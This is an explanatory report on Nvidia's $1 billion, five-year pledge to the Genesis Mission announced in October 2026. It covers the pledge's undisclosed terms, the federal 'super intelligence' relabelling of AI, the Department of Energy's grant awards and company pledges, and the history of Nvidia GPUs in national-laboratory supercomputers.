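# Nvidia's $1 billion commitment to US science (October 2026)

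## What Nvidia announced on October 8, 2026

On October 8, 2026, Nvidia, the California company whose chips run much of the world's artificial intelligence (AI), announced commitments to US science that it values at $1 billion over five years. It made the announcement at "Science: A New Golden Age", a White House summit in Washington, D.C., and named quantum computing, healthcare and energy security among the fields it wants to strengthen. Nvidia says the pledge will support university research, US quantum computing, and cloud providers that serve government needs. The pledge is part of a wider set of company contributions to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme led by the Department of Energy to speed up science with AI.

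US officials, industry leaders and members of the science community attended the summit (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years*). The White House announced its own package of science initiatives the same day (*Trump Administration Announces the Most Ambitious Set of Science Initiatives This Century*, 2026). President Donald Trump also presented medals to four technology executives: Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and chief executive; Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google; Elon Musk; and Lisa Su, who runs the rival chip company AMD. According to an Associated Press caption in *The Week of Oct 12, 2026* (2026), a science-policy newsletter from the American Institute of Physics, all four received the National Medal of Science. The White House's *President Trump Presents National Medals of Science* (2026) reports that Trump also presented the National Medal of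 Technology and Innovation that day.

### What Nvidia sells

Nvidia designs graphics processing units, or GPUs, and sells them as single chips, in servers, and in systems large enough to fill a data centre. An ordinary processor has a few powerful cores that work quickly through varied instructions, while a GPU has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that carry out the same operation on many numbers at once. Engineers first built such chips to work out the colour of every pixel on a screen, but the design also suits much scientific computing. A climate model divides the atmosphere into cells and applies the same equations to each of them. Running a neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers. Both tasks split easily into pieces that can run in parallel. GPUs speed up a calculation much less when every step depends on the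 one before it.

A programmer needs software to break a calculation into pieces and send them to the GPU. Nvidia's platform for this is CUDA. The programmer writes one small function, and CUDA runs it in thousands of parallel threads, each on its own part of the data. Nvidia also provides libraries of ready-made routines for common jobs such as linear algebra, so a chemist or an astronomer can use a GPU without writing much low-level code. CUDA programs run on Nvidia's GPUs, and moving them to another maker's chips usually takes extra work. In a handout about its US operations, Nvidia says it has 19,000 staff in the country and one million US developers in its support programme.

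The Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories are among Nvidia's most prominent scientific customers. They include Argonne, near Chicago, Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Los Alamos in New Mexico. The department pays universities, companies and nonprofits to run nearly all the laboratories. The laboratories have equipment that few universities could afford alone, such as particle accelerators, powerful X-ray sources and supercomputers, and outside scientists can apply to use much of it.

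Compute credits let the holder use a provider's computers up to a stated value. If a research group has $100,000 in credits, the provider deducts each hour of use, at a price it sets, until the balance reaches zero. The group cannot spend the credits on a student's salary, a microscope, or a competitor's computers. Credits are a type of in-kind contribution, which is support given as goods or services instead of cash, with a value assigned by the giver.

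Nvidia has supported public research in kind before. Sumability's *U.S. Launches National AI Research Resource to Advance Innovation*, a short digest of a company blog post, lists an Nvidia contribution of $30 million in technology over two years to the pilot of the National AI Research Resource. This US National Science Foundation (NSF) programme gives researchers access to computing, data and AI models. The contribution included business AI software and use of DGX Cloud, Nvidia's rented supercomputing service.

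### The three uses

Reporters differ slightly on what universities will receive. Constantin writes that the pledge will support university research, which could mean grants, equipment or computing time. Yang (杨), in *英伟达拟5年投入10亿美元*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, writes more specifically that Nvidia will help US higher-education research institutions obtain computing and "super intelligence" infrastructure, so universities would get access to machines. AIP also suggests support in kind, since it includes Nvidia's $1 billion in a larger total of computing credits and AI tools from eleven companies. Yang's version is probably more reliable because the article closely follows the order and phrasing of a company announcement, though neither source rules out some cash.

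Nvidia speaks of investing in US leadership in quantum computing. A quantum computer stores information in quantum states and, for certain problems, could need far fewer steps than any conventional computer. "Investing" could mean several things, such as buying shares in quantum start-ups or providing laboratory equipment, free software, or the GPUs that researchers use to simulate and control quantum hardware. It is unclear from the reports which of these Nvidia intends.

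The support for cloud providers, which rent out computing over the internet, is the least clear part of the pledge. *英伟达承诺5年投入10亿美元助力美国“超级智能”* (Cailian Press 财联社, 2026) describes these providers as serving the mission needs of the US government. They might pass the support on to researchers as cheaper computing. They might also use it to build capacity for agencies whose work has little to do with research, which the published description of the pledge does not rule out.

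Nvidia also invited members of the science community to collaborate with it on research, using its computing and what it calls its "super intelligence infrastructure". It said it is collaborating on several of the larger Genesis Mission grants, the Phase II awards, in quantum computing, fusion, accelerator design and microelectronics. It is unclear whether Nvidia counts its part in those projects towards the $1 billion.

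Reports differ on whether the pledge covers the national laboratories. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA's $1 Billion Plan Aims To Supercharge America's AI Science Race*, lists laboratory infrastructure among the pledge's aims, alongside scientific research and quantum computing. Constantin, Yang and Cailian Press mention the laboratories only as background, in passages on more than two decades of joint work and on a supercomputer for Argonne that Nvidia announced in 2025. Since these three reports agree closely on the list of uses, the safer reading is that the Argonne supercomputer and its companions are earlier projects, separate from the new $1 billion. A laboratory could still benefit indirectly, for instance as a partner of a university or a customer of one of the cloud providers.

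### Huang's statement

Huang's written statement begins, "President Trump's Genesis Mission is launching a new golden age of American discovery." He calls the $1 billion an "investment" and says that with it Nvidia is "putting advanced Super Intelligence in the hands of America's scientists" to speed up breakthroughs in medicine, energy and materials. He ends by saying this is how the country "turns scientific leadership into industrial leadership" and creates jobs from innovation.

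His list of fields differs slightly from the one in the announcement. It includes materials instead of quantum computing, although quantum computing is the only field for which the pledge earmarks support. Healthcare and energy appear in some form on both lists but have no earmarked support. Money or machines for them would have to come through the universities or the cloud providers, and how much reaches a cancer laboratory or a battery group would depend on choices that those institutions, or Nvidia, have not yet made public.

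In business, "investment" ordinarily means money spent in the hope of a return, but some reports describe the pledge more loosely. dpa-AFX's *NVIDIA Commits $1 Bln To Advance U.S. Science Over Five Years* (2026) refers to "commitments valued at $1 billion", and both Chinese reports refer to resources worth that sum. A company giving $1 billion in cash would have little reason to mention its value, so the wording suggests that the pledge consists at least partly of goods and services, with Nvidia setting the figure. Nvidia has not confirmed this inference.

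### Terms that Nvidia has not given

Nvidia did not say how it would divide the $1 billion among the three uses. Constantin notes the omission, and Lilly writes that the company has not disclosed an itemised account. Nvidia's announcements are consistent with universities receiving most of the money or a small fraction of it.

The pledge covers five years, and the reports give no yearly amounts or interim targets. An even spread would come to $200 million a year, but Nvidia has not promised one. The company could deliver most of the value in the fifth year and still meet the pledge. If chips keep improving, the same sum would probably buy more computing by then than it does now, so the timing affects what scientists get.

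No reporter names a recipient, whether a university, a quantum company or a cloud provider, and none describes a way to apply. Nvidia's invitation to scientists indicates that it is open to proposals, but no reporter says who is eligible, when proposals are due, or who will choose between them.

Constantin, Yang and Cailian Press also mention no promise by Nvidia to publish what it delivers, and no federal body assigned to check. Unreleased agreements between Nvidia and the Department of Energy may contain such terms. Based on the public record, though, an outsider in 2031 would have no list of deliveries to compare with Nvidia's commitment.

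Nvidia was more specific about an earlier project, a $152 million partnership with the NSF. The partners named the recipient, the research institute Ai2, at the outset and said it would produce AI models that were trained on scientific data and literature and could handle more than text. Crowdfund Insider's *NSF, NVIDIA Launch $152M Partnership for Open-Source AI Models* reports that the first applications were to be in materials science, biology and energy research. Anyone can check whether Ai2 has released such models. The comparison is a little unfair to the new pledge, which is several times larger, covers many institutions, and was only announced in October. A company may reasonably settle the sum first and choose recipients later, but Nvidia has not said that it is doing so or when it will choose.

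### "Super intelligence"

The announcement uses the phrase "super intelligence" throughout, which had become an official term nine days earlier. Trump had proposed it on September 22, 2026, around the time of his speech to the United Nations General Assembly, as Walker (2026) reported in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*. He complained that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence".

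On September 29 Trump signed an executive order that makes the change official. The order, described in Stanciuc (2026), *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" in their letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt, and the rest applies only as far as the law allows. The White House says it made the change because the old name implies tools that merely copy human thinking. That name dates to a 1955 proposal by the computer scientist John McCarthy for a research workshop at Dartmouth College.

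The order binds federal agencies, but Nvidia, a private company, adopted the term voluntarily, as other large technology firms have been doing. Cailian Press remarks that the usage matches the administration's preference. Huang was more closely connected to the relabelling than most. Stanciuc reports that his signature appears with those of five other technology leaders on the second of two pages that Trump posted from the order. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) describes a separate accord that technology executives signed at the time, and the signatures may belong to that accord.

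In law, the new term "super intelligence" means whatever federal law already defines as AI. That definition, in *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting a real or virtual environment, in pursuit of objectives that people have set. The system takes in information, turns it into a model by automated analysis, and uses the model to work out options. A program that forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand can meet this definition, and so can one that recommends films. The definition applies regardless of how capable the system is compared with a person.

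Under the official meaning of "super intelligence", Huang is promising advanced AI, and the "super intelligence infrastructure" in the invitation is computing equipment and software for running it. Researchers already used "superintelligence" to mean hypothetical machines that exceed human capabilities across a broad range of tasks, as Tech Times UK pointed out in *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) a week before the order. A reader who had that meaning in mind would conclude from Huang's statement that Nvidia has machines cleverer than any scientist and is about to give them away. The statement is no evidence that Nvidia has built, or plans to build, anything that surpasses human ability.

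The two senses are hard to tell apart in print. Constantin keeps the capital letters in Huang's "Super Intelligence", which suggest an official name, while Lilly prints the same sentence in lower case. The standfirst to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, an analysis of the order for a professional association of privacy specialists, spells the official term "superintelligence", the same as the older concept. Dickey expects the change to make things difficult for organisations that manage AI under written policies, because the government's vocabulary is changing but their legal definitions are not.

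The definitions may soon change. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until November 28, 2026, to draft a definition of super intelligence for Congress and advise whether it should replace the definition of AI in the statute. No published draft had appeared in news coverage by early December, though Kratsios may have submitted one privately. Congress would have to pass a law to replace the current definition.

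## The Genesis Mission and the Washington summit

Nvidia made its pledge to the Genesis Mission, which Trump created by executive order on November 24, 2025. He put the Department of Energy in charge, and Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs the work. According to the department's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025), the aim is to double the productivity and impact of US spending on science and engineering within a decade. Research has no agreed unit of output, so checking the result in 2035 would first require choosing a measure, such as papers, patents or new drugs.

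The order prioritizes six fields: biotechnology, quantum information science, nuclear energy (both fission and fusion), computer chips and other microelectronics, advanced manufacturing, and critical materials. Critical materials are metals and minerals, such as the rare earths, that industry needs and could struggle to obtain. Medicine and much university research fall outside the department's remit, so Trump also told his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to coordinate with other agencies. The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) lists the NSF, the National Institutes of Health and the National Institute of Standards and Technology among these agencies.

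The order instructed Energy Secretary Chris Wright to set up ways for agencies to work with outside partners that have advanced AI, data or computing, according to GovCIO, a trade publication on government technology. On December 18, 2025, Wright, Kratsios and Gil met representatives of 24 technology companies, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI. *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* (Long, 2025) described it as the first official meeting on the order. Nvidia was involved within a month of the launch, almost ten months before it announced the $1 billion.

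### The shared platform

The Department of Energy is building the American Science and Security Platform. *The Genesis Mission* (Department of Energy, 2025) describes it as a system that connects supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and datasets. The laboratories already have all of these, but a scientist who needs several of them usually has to apply for each one separately and move the data between them.

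On a fully connected platform, a search for a new battery material might start with an AI model, trained on past measurements, proposing a few hundred compounds. A supercomputer would simulate each compound, and the team would drop the unstable ones. In an automated laboratory, robots would then mix, heat and measure samples to make and test the most promising of the rest. The model would use those measurements to propose a better batch. Scientists can already do each step, and the department hopes to save the time they lose between steps.

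In December 2025 the department announced more than $320 million in awards to begin building the platform. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's overview, *Genesis Mission*, describes one of the platform's main parts, the American Science Cloud, which links the department's computers, instruments, data and fast networks. The system is federated, which generally means that each laboratory runs its own machines while shared software lets researchers elsewhere use them. A scientist could use it to train a large model, run a simulation across several sites, or send measurements straight from an instrument to a computer.

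The Transformational AI Models Consortium, or ModCon, develops the AI software. Its members come from the national laboratories, universities and industry. They work on models that combine several kinds of data, tools that prepare raw datasets for training models, and AI agents, programs that carry out a chain of tasks with little supervision. They also develop tests of accuracy and safety. The White House assigned the October pledges to the Genesis Mission Consortium, a body separate from ModCon through which companies contribute tools and computing.

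Researchers on the programme can use Aurora, an existing supercomputer at Argonne. StorageReview, a publication on data-centre hardware, expected the first fully operational Genesis system to be Lux, at Oak Ridge, with funded projects due to start on it in October 2026. Lux runs on chips from AMD, a competitor of Nvidia. Nvidia has made the largest pledge to the programme, but ALCF describes the two Nvidia systems planned for Argonne, Solstice and Equinox, as still in the early stages of development.

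### How the department chooses projects

On March 17, 2026, the Department of Energy invited research teams to compete for $293 million. *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission* (2026) describes a call for teams from several disciplines to apply new AI models to more than 20 national challenges. Six of the department's offices, including those for science, nuclear energy and electricity, issued the call together. Mississippi State University's *Genesis Mission*, a guide for its researchers, lists 21 challenge topics and about 99 narrower focus areas. The topics range from practical problems, such as forecasting the water available for energy production, to basic physics.

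Applicants could request one of two grant sizes. A Phase I award pays $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months. According to Sandia National Laboratories, which leads six of the projects, each team must design a workflow that combines AI with scientific investigation, then evaluate whether it brings benefits such as faster discovery, better predictions, new insights or better experiments. One project received $720,000 to look for better error-correcting codes for quantum computers, according to the University of Maryland. Today's codes need a lot of hardware to protect one unit of quantum information, and conventional methods of finding better codes require too much computing.

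A Phase II award pays $6 million to $15 million over three years to a larger team from several institutions. In 2026 teams could apply for either phase directly. Phase I teams can also compete for a Phase II award later, and may first merge with other teams, drop members or add new ones. If a Phase I team does not win a Phase II award, its project ends.

Every Phase II team needs at least one partner from a national laboratory and one from industry, and the call asked for binding letters of commitment from partners. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that the department encouraged industry partners for Phase I but did not require them. The Phase II requirement favours companies like Nvidia, which supply chips, software and engineers that are useful in almost any field. Such a company can join dozens of teams without leading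 any, whereas a maker of fusion magnets can join only a handful.

The Department of Energy first encouraged team members to submit linked applications, but it changed this guidance during the competition. Its *Genesis Mission RFA FAQs* (2026) records that from April 17 it "very strongly" encouraged a single application from one lead institution, with the other members as subcontractors. Under that arrangement, the lead institution receives the grant and passes on each partner's share.

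Winning the competition does not guarantee funding. The department negotiates terms with each team it selects and reserves the right to withdraw a selection for any reason until it issues the award. Berkeley Lab is a partner in 39 projects led by other institutions and describes them as pending final funding agreements.

### The first selections and the wider programme

The Department of Energy announced its first selections on July 22, 2026, at a Genesis Mission summit in Washington. It chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, according to The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, so fewer than 6% of applications succeeded. The department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) calls this the largest response to a funding opportunity in the department's history.

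Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits 4. Companies lead only about 7% of the projects but are the largest group of participants, with 157 on the teams, compared with 142 universities and 16 national laboratories. Kratsios had just released a report urging the government to direct research money towards individual scientists and AI-ready systems rather than universities. These selections show no such shift, since universities lead 60% of the projects.

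The sums published for the July awards do not quite match. AIP reported that the department was putting over $250 million of its budget into the awards. The University of Maryland describes the $250 million as Phase I funding for all 278 projects, but 278 grants at the maximum of $750,000 would total only $208.5 million. A single large award probably explains the difference. The department's biggest selection was a three-year, $60 million project to use AI to deliver nuclear facilities faster and lower their running costs. Penn State (2026) names the first Phase II award as Prometheus, led by Idaho National Laboratory. If Prometheus is the $60 million project, about $190 million is left for the other 277, or roughly $686,000 each, which fits the Phase I range. Prometheus would also have received four times the normal Phase II maximum.

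On the same day, Kratsios extended the programme beyond the Department of Energy. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) reports more than $5 billion in federal commitments and more than 15 participating agencies. According to GovConWire, a news site for government contractors, the agencies will contribute research awards, datasets and facilities, and will use the platform the Department of Energy is building. The Department of Defense told the summit it was on track to commit over $200 million from its 2026 budget, with over $1.3 billion to follow. The federal sums are not necessarily new money.

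Companies also made their first large round of promises at this summit. The department had set up the Genesis Mission Consortium in February 2026, and by July its members had committed more than $800 million. The Department of Energy (2026) said these commitments included computing and credits, access to AI models, cloud services, scientific expertise, research partnerships and direct funding, so at least some of the total was cash. Google's share was $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens. Tokens are the small pieces of text or other data that a model processes, and AI companies commonly charge by the token.

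### The awards of October 8

By the time of the "Science: A New Golden Age" summit, the programme had several hundred projects and a list of corporate contributors. On the day of the summit, the Department of Energy announced 12 more Phase II awards, worth a total of $159 million, and 6 more Phase I awards. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) gives a first-year total of 297 projects. The 278 from July and the 18 new ones make 296, so the department must have added one more at some point.

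The new Phase II awards average $13.25 million, near the top of the range. Including the July awards, the department has selected projects worth more than $409 million, above the $293 million it offered in March. Some of the difference may depend on future budgets, because the Phase II grants run for three years.

*Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reported that the department announced $96 million for early-career researchers the same day, along with a new graduate fellowship and an effort to speed up the development of fault-tolerant quantum computers. The department and the NSF also announced an investment in autonomous laboratories.

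The Phase II projects cover many scientific fields. The University of California San Diego will enlarge a database of RNA structures fivefold, so that AI models trained on it can help engineer hardier crops. A team at the University of California Irvine will map and manage underground reservoirs for geothermal energy, and one at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign will look for better ways to extract rare earths from US sources. The University of Washington will work on enzyme design, and MIT on calculations of how fundamental particles behave.

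These projects on the department's list match the four fields in which Nvidia says it is collaborating on Phase II awards:

| Field | Project | Lead institution |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum computing | Application-Aware Error Correcting Codesign for Scientific Quantum Computing (ASQC) | Harvard University |
| Fusion | AI-enabled digital twin platform for SPARC | Commonwealth Fusion Systems |
| Accelerator design | Multi-office Accelerator Team Core (MOAT-Core) | Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory |
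| Microelectronics | Accelerating Extreme Environment Specs-to-Silicon (AXESS) | Fermilab |

Ian Buck, Nvidia's vice president for large-scale and high-performance computing, said in December that the company was involved in all of the programme's Phase II work, which would include these four. Without his statement, a match of subject would be weak evidence that Nvidia belongs to a particular team. The department announced only a total for the awards, so the average of $13.25 million is the best available guide to what each team will receive.

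The fusion project provides the most direct evidence that Nvidia's work began before the federal award. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), a company in Devens, Massachusetts, is building SPARC to show that a fusion device can produce more energy than it takes to heat the fuel. Nuclear News' *CFS working with NVIDIA, Siemens on SPARC digital twin* (2026) reported in January that CFS was working with Nvidia and the German engineering group Siemens on a digital twin of SPARC, a computer model that engineers compare with measurements from the real machine. CFS wanted to use the twin to run simulations and test hypotheses quickly. Nvidia was therefore working on the twin at least nine months before the award. If Nvidia counts this work towards its $1 billion, part of the pledge will be for work it was already doing.

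MOAT-Core is a shared AI platform for designing and running particle accelerators, which physicists use to study matter and produce intense X-rays. The wider MOAT collaboration has seven member laboratories. Fermilab, the particle-physics laboratory near Chicago, expects the platform to reduce operating costs and shorten commissioning, the months of testing and tuning before a new machine is ready. Fermilab's own project, AXESS, is meant to speed up the design of microchips that survive in space, under heavy radiation or at extremely low temperatures. "Specs-to-silicon" means the path from a list of requirements to a working chip.

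Harvard's project, ASQC, deals with errors in quantum computers, which make them far more often than ordinary chips do. Engineers correct these errors by spreading each piece of information over many physical components. The words "application-aware" suggest the team will design the error correction, the hardware and the scientific calculation to suit each other, instead of using one general method for every problem.

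### The eleven company pledges

The White House announced that 11 companies had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits to the Genesis Mission Consortium:

| Company | Pledge |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | $1 billion |
| AMD | $500 million |
| OpenAI | $200 million |
| Anthropic | $150 million |
| Google | $150 million |
| AMP | $100 million |
| Emerald AI | $100 million |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | $50 million |
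| Armada | $50 million |
| Crusoe | $50 million |
| Micron | $50 million |

The amounts add up exactly to the White House total. Wilkinson gives the same figures for the three largest pledges, and 凤凰网's *英伟达、AMD、OpenAI等巨头承诺24亿美元，特朗普政府借AI推动联邦科研* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, gives them for the five largest. Both reports take their figures from the White House, so their agreement shows little more than that they copied the numbers correctly. Nobody outside the companies has published a valuation of what they promised.

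The companies sell very different things. Nvidia and AMD design processors, and Micron makes memory chips. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their AI models. AWS, Google and Crusoe rent out computing, Armada builds portable data centres, and Emerald AI makes software that adjusts a data centre's power use to the needs of the grid. The $2.4 billion is therefore spread across products that can't replace one another. Grid software, for example, is little help to a biologist who needs GPU time. Nvidia's pledge is about 42% of the total, and Nvidia and AMD together account for 62.5%.

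The White House also describes the money more narrowly than Nvidia does. Nvidia's plans for quantum computing and cloud providers could reach well beyond the programme's own research teams, so the $1 billion may not all be for projects like those with Genesis awards.

凤凰网 notes that demand for computing at the largest cloud companies already exceeds supply, that prices are high, and that it is unclear how the companies will reserve capacity for researchers. Credits may not give researchers priority over paying customers, so a team with a large balance could still have to wait for machines if a provider is full.

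Four technology executives received the National Medal of Science that day: Huang, Su, Brin and Musk. Huang and Su lead the two companies with the largest pledges, and Google, which Brin co-founded, is also on the list. None of Musk's companies is among the eleven. Congress created the medal in 1959 to honour contributions to science, and most recipients have been researchers. The overlap does not show that the medals were a reward for the pledges, or the reverse, since Huang and Su also lead the companies whose processors run many of the world's scientific computers.

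### The programme in December 2026

On December 2, 2026, Nvidia published a conversation between Gil and Buck about the programme's first year. EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (2026) summarises it. Nvidia put the contributions at $2.5 billion from 70 partners. The White House had attributed $2.4 billion to 11 companies in October, and Consortium members had already promised more than $800 million in July. If all three figures count the same kinds of support, at least $700 million of the July commitments must be counted again in the October total, and the October announcements added at most about $1.7 billion.

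Buck said that Nvidia was involved in more than 170 Phase I projects and all 14 of the larger Phase II projects. That would leave 283 of the programme's 297 projects in Phase I, with Nvidia involved in about 60% of them. The project missing from the October count may be a Phase II project selected between the two summits. Prometheus and the 12 awards made in October account for only 13 of the 14, and one more would reconcile both totals. Buck's figures do not measure Nvidia's contribution to each project, which could range from a team of engineers to a software licence.

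Nvidia also described the pledge more specifically than it had in October. EconoTimes reports that the company committed $1 billion in "computing resources, staff and expertise" over five years. That supports the view that most or all of the pledge is in kind. The total could depend heavily on how Nvidia prices its engineers' time.

The article dates the commitment to July, three months before the public announcement. Nvidia may have reached an agreement with the department in July without announcing it. The Consortium's July total is unlikely to have included the full $1 billion, because the department described that total as "more than $800 million".

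Gil said the laboratories' 40,000 scientists and engineers will use enormous numbers of tokens. He estimated that about 75% of these would have to come from open models, which anyone can run and adapt, to keep costs down. Outside providers would host the models, and the laboratories would add their own data and specialist knowledge to existing models instead of building leading models themselves. The department had launched an open models initiative in August. Gil's plan may help explain why Nvidia included cloud providers in its pledge, since many of them run open models on Nvidia's chips.

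Most of the expansion to other agencies was still to come. Gil said that 15 agencies would bring their own funding and research communities to the platform in 2027, and he told the same audience that he wanted to build an "Internet of Science". On November 20, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) described him as also defending the programme against reports that his office was diverting research funds to it.

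*The Genesis Mission*, a funding notice from the New Jersey Institute of Technology, gives December 17, 2026, as the deadline for Phase I teams to apply for Phase II. That is less than five months after the July selections, so even a team that started work immediately would have to apply with its nine-month project only a little more than half finished.

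## Nvidia and the US national laboratories since the 2000s

When Nvidia announced the pledge, it cited more than two decades of work with the national laboratories. That would mean the work began before October 2006, some months before Nvidia released CUDA and six years before a national laboratory opened its first large GPU supercomputer. gentic.news also mentioned two decades of collaboration when it covered a talk by Energy Secretary Chris Wright and Nvidia's Ian Buck in May 2026, but did not identify the first project.

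Around 2000, laboratory scientists began putting ordinary PC graphics cards into clusters to draw the results of simulations too big for one workstation. In 2004 Patrick McCormick and colleagues, at Los Alamos and the University of Utah, presented Scout, a programming language for analysing data on a graphics chip. Until then, a scientist who wanted such a chip to do arithmetic usually had to express the calculation as a drawing task. The data went in as an image, the formula became a rule for colouring pixels, and the answer came back as a picture. Scout let scientists write the formula directly and did the conversion for them.

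Scout shows that laboratory staff were programming graphics chips by 2004, 22 years before the pledge, though this is weaker evidence than a joint project with Nvidia would be. The first large project came in September 2009, when Oak Ridge said it would build a supercomputer around Fermi, Nvidia's next chip design. Nvidia's claim of "more than two decades" is plausible if it includes graphics work and sales of ordinary cards, but about 17 years is easier to document for large-scale scientific computing.

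### Why the laboratories moved to GPUs

The laboratories changed chips mainly because of electricity use. The usual ranking of supercomputers is the TOP500, a twice-yearly list based on how fast each machine solves a huge set of linear equations. The test uses 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 significant digits, and speed is given in petaflops, or million billion calculations a second. In November 2009 the fastest machine on the list was Oak Ridge's Jaguar, which used only ordinary processors. It reached 1.76 petaflops and drew about 7 megawatts, as much as several thousand homes.

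The next goal was an exaflop, or 1,000 petaflops. At Jaguar's efficiency, an exaflop machine would have needed about 4 gigawatts, the output of several nuclear reactors. The Department of Energy was aiming for about 20 megawatts, so it needed chips that did roughly 200 times as much work per watt.

By the mid-2000s, manufacturers could no longer make ordinary processors much faster by raising their clock speed. A chip's power use rises with its clock speed and with the square of its voltage. For decades, manufacturers had lowered the voltage each time they shrank the transistors, so they could raise the clock speed without overheating the chip. Once the voltage had almost stopped falling, higher clock speeds produced more heat.

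A GPU gets round this by doing more calculations at once at a lower clock speed. It also uses more of its energy for arithmetic. An ordinary core uses much of its power to fetch instructions, predict which one comes next and reorder them, while a GPU has one set of control circuits directing many arithmetic units.

Los Alamos had already tried a similar idea with a different chip. Its Roadrunner supercomputer, which in 2008 became the first machine to pass one petaflop, did most of its arithmetic on IBM's Cell processors, close relatives of the PlayStation 3's chip. IBM stopped developing Cell, while GPUs had a large video game market to fund each new generation.

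### Rewriting the codes

A program written for ordinary processors gains nothing from a GPU until someone changes it. The programmer first measures which parts take the most time and looks for work in them that can run in parallel. The data often needs a new layout, because a GPU reads memory efficiently only when neighbouring threads use neighbouring values. On the early machines, the GPU had its own memory, connected to the main processor by a slow link, so a program that sent data back and forth at every step could lose all the time the GPU saved.

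Moving only part of a program also limits the benefit. If code that takes up a fraction *p* of the running time moves to the GPU and runs *s* times faster there, the whole program speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). On a GPU that is 20 times faster, moving 90% of the work makes the program 6.9 times as fast, and moving 99% makes it 16.8 times as fast. Moving the last few routines, which are often awkward to work on, therefore makes a large difference.

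Before its first GPU supercomputer opened, Oak Ridge set up teams to convert six important codes to run on GPUs. The codes covered combustion, climate, magnetic materials, molecular motion, radiation and the behaviour of neutrons in reactors. Laboratory staff later estimated that converting each code took one to three person-years. The teams spent most of that time reorganising the code, whichever GPU language they used. Some of the reorganised codes also ran much faster on ordinary processors.

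The laboratories later wrote software to avoid repeating this work for every new chip. Programmers using Kokkos, from Sandia, or RAJA, from Lawrence Livermore in California, write a loop once, and the library adapts it to GPUs from different makers.

### From Titan to Perlmutter

The table lists each machine's Nvidia GPUs and TOP500 results. The speeds for Summit and Perlmutter come from runs made after they first appeared on the list.

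| Machine | Laboratory | Opened | Nvidia GPUs | Measured speed (petaflops) | Gigaflops per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titan | Oak Ridge | 2012 | 18,688 | 17.6 | 2.1 |
| Summit | Oak Ridge | 2018 | 27,648 | 148.6 | 14.7 |
| Sierra | Lawrence Livermore | 2018 | 17,280 | 94.6 | 12.7 |
| Perlmutter | Lawrence Berkeley | 2021 | 6,144 | 70.9 | 27.4 |

Oak Ridge built Titan by upgrading Jaguar and kept its 200 cabinets. Titan had 18,688 nodes, or separate computers, each with one AMD processor and one Nvidia GPU. It was ten times as fast as Jaguar was in 2009 and used about 18% more power. It entered the TOP500 in first place in November 2012. Scientists used it to study subjects such as combustion, nuclear reactors and new materials until Oak Ridge shut it down in 2019.

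Each Summit node had six Nvidia Volta GPUs with circuits called tensor cores, which multiply small tables of low-precision numbers very quickly. Neural networks tolerate low precision well, so the same machine could serve both simulation and AI. In 2018 a team from Berkeley Lab, Oak Ridge and Nvidia trained a network on Summit to find tropical cyclones and other extreme weather in climate data. The program passed one exaflop with 16-bit numbers, several times Summit's speed on the 64-bit TOP500 test. Nvidia's participation in the project is better evidence of collaboration than a sale would be.

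Summit also ran conventional simulations. In early 2020 two researchers used it to test more than 8,000 compounds against a model of the coronavirus's spike protein and picked out 77 for laboratory study. The simulations did not show that any of the compounds worked as a drug.

Sierra, similar in design to Summit, went to Lawrence Livermore for nuclear weapons work. The United States has not conducted an explosive nuclear test since 1992, and its weapons laboratories rely on simulation to judge how ageing warheads would behave. The department ordered the two machines together in 2014, in contracts worth $325 million. IBM was the main contractor and Nvidia supplied the GPUs.

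Thousands of scientists use Perlmutter for unclassified research. One of its first jobs was to process images from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, a telescope survey that maps millions of galaxies. Astronomers wanted each night's results quickly enough to decide where to point the telescope the next night. Perlmutter does almost twice as many calculations per watt as Summit, which opened three years earlier.

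### The exascale machines

None of the first three US exascale machines used Nvidia GPUs. Oak Ridge's Frontier passed one exaflop in May 2022 with about 37,000 AMD GPUs. Argonne's Aurora followed in May 2024 with 63,744 Intel GPUs. Lawrence Livermore's El Capitan reached 1.74 exaflops in November 2024 with AMD chips that each combine a CPU and a GPU.

El Capitan and Frontier ranked first and second on the TOP500 in October 2025, according to Zhang's *DOE to Build Nine New Supercomputers at National Labs* (2025), although China no longer lets the list's compilers test some of its best machines. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Department of Energy and AMD cut a $1 billion deal* credited both machines to AMD's partnership with the Department of Energy. Frontier achieved about 52 gigaflops per watt in 2022, so the laboratories could get the energy savings that drew them to GPUs from more than one maker.

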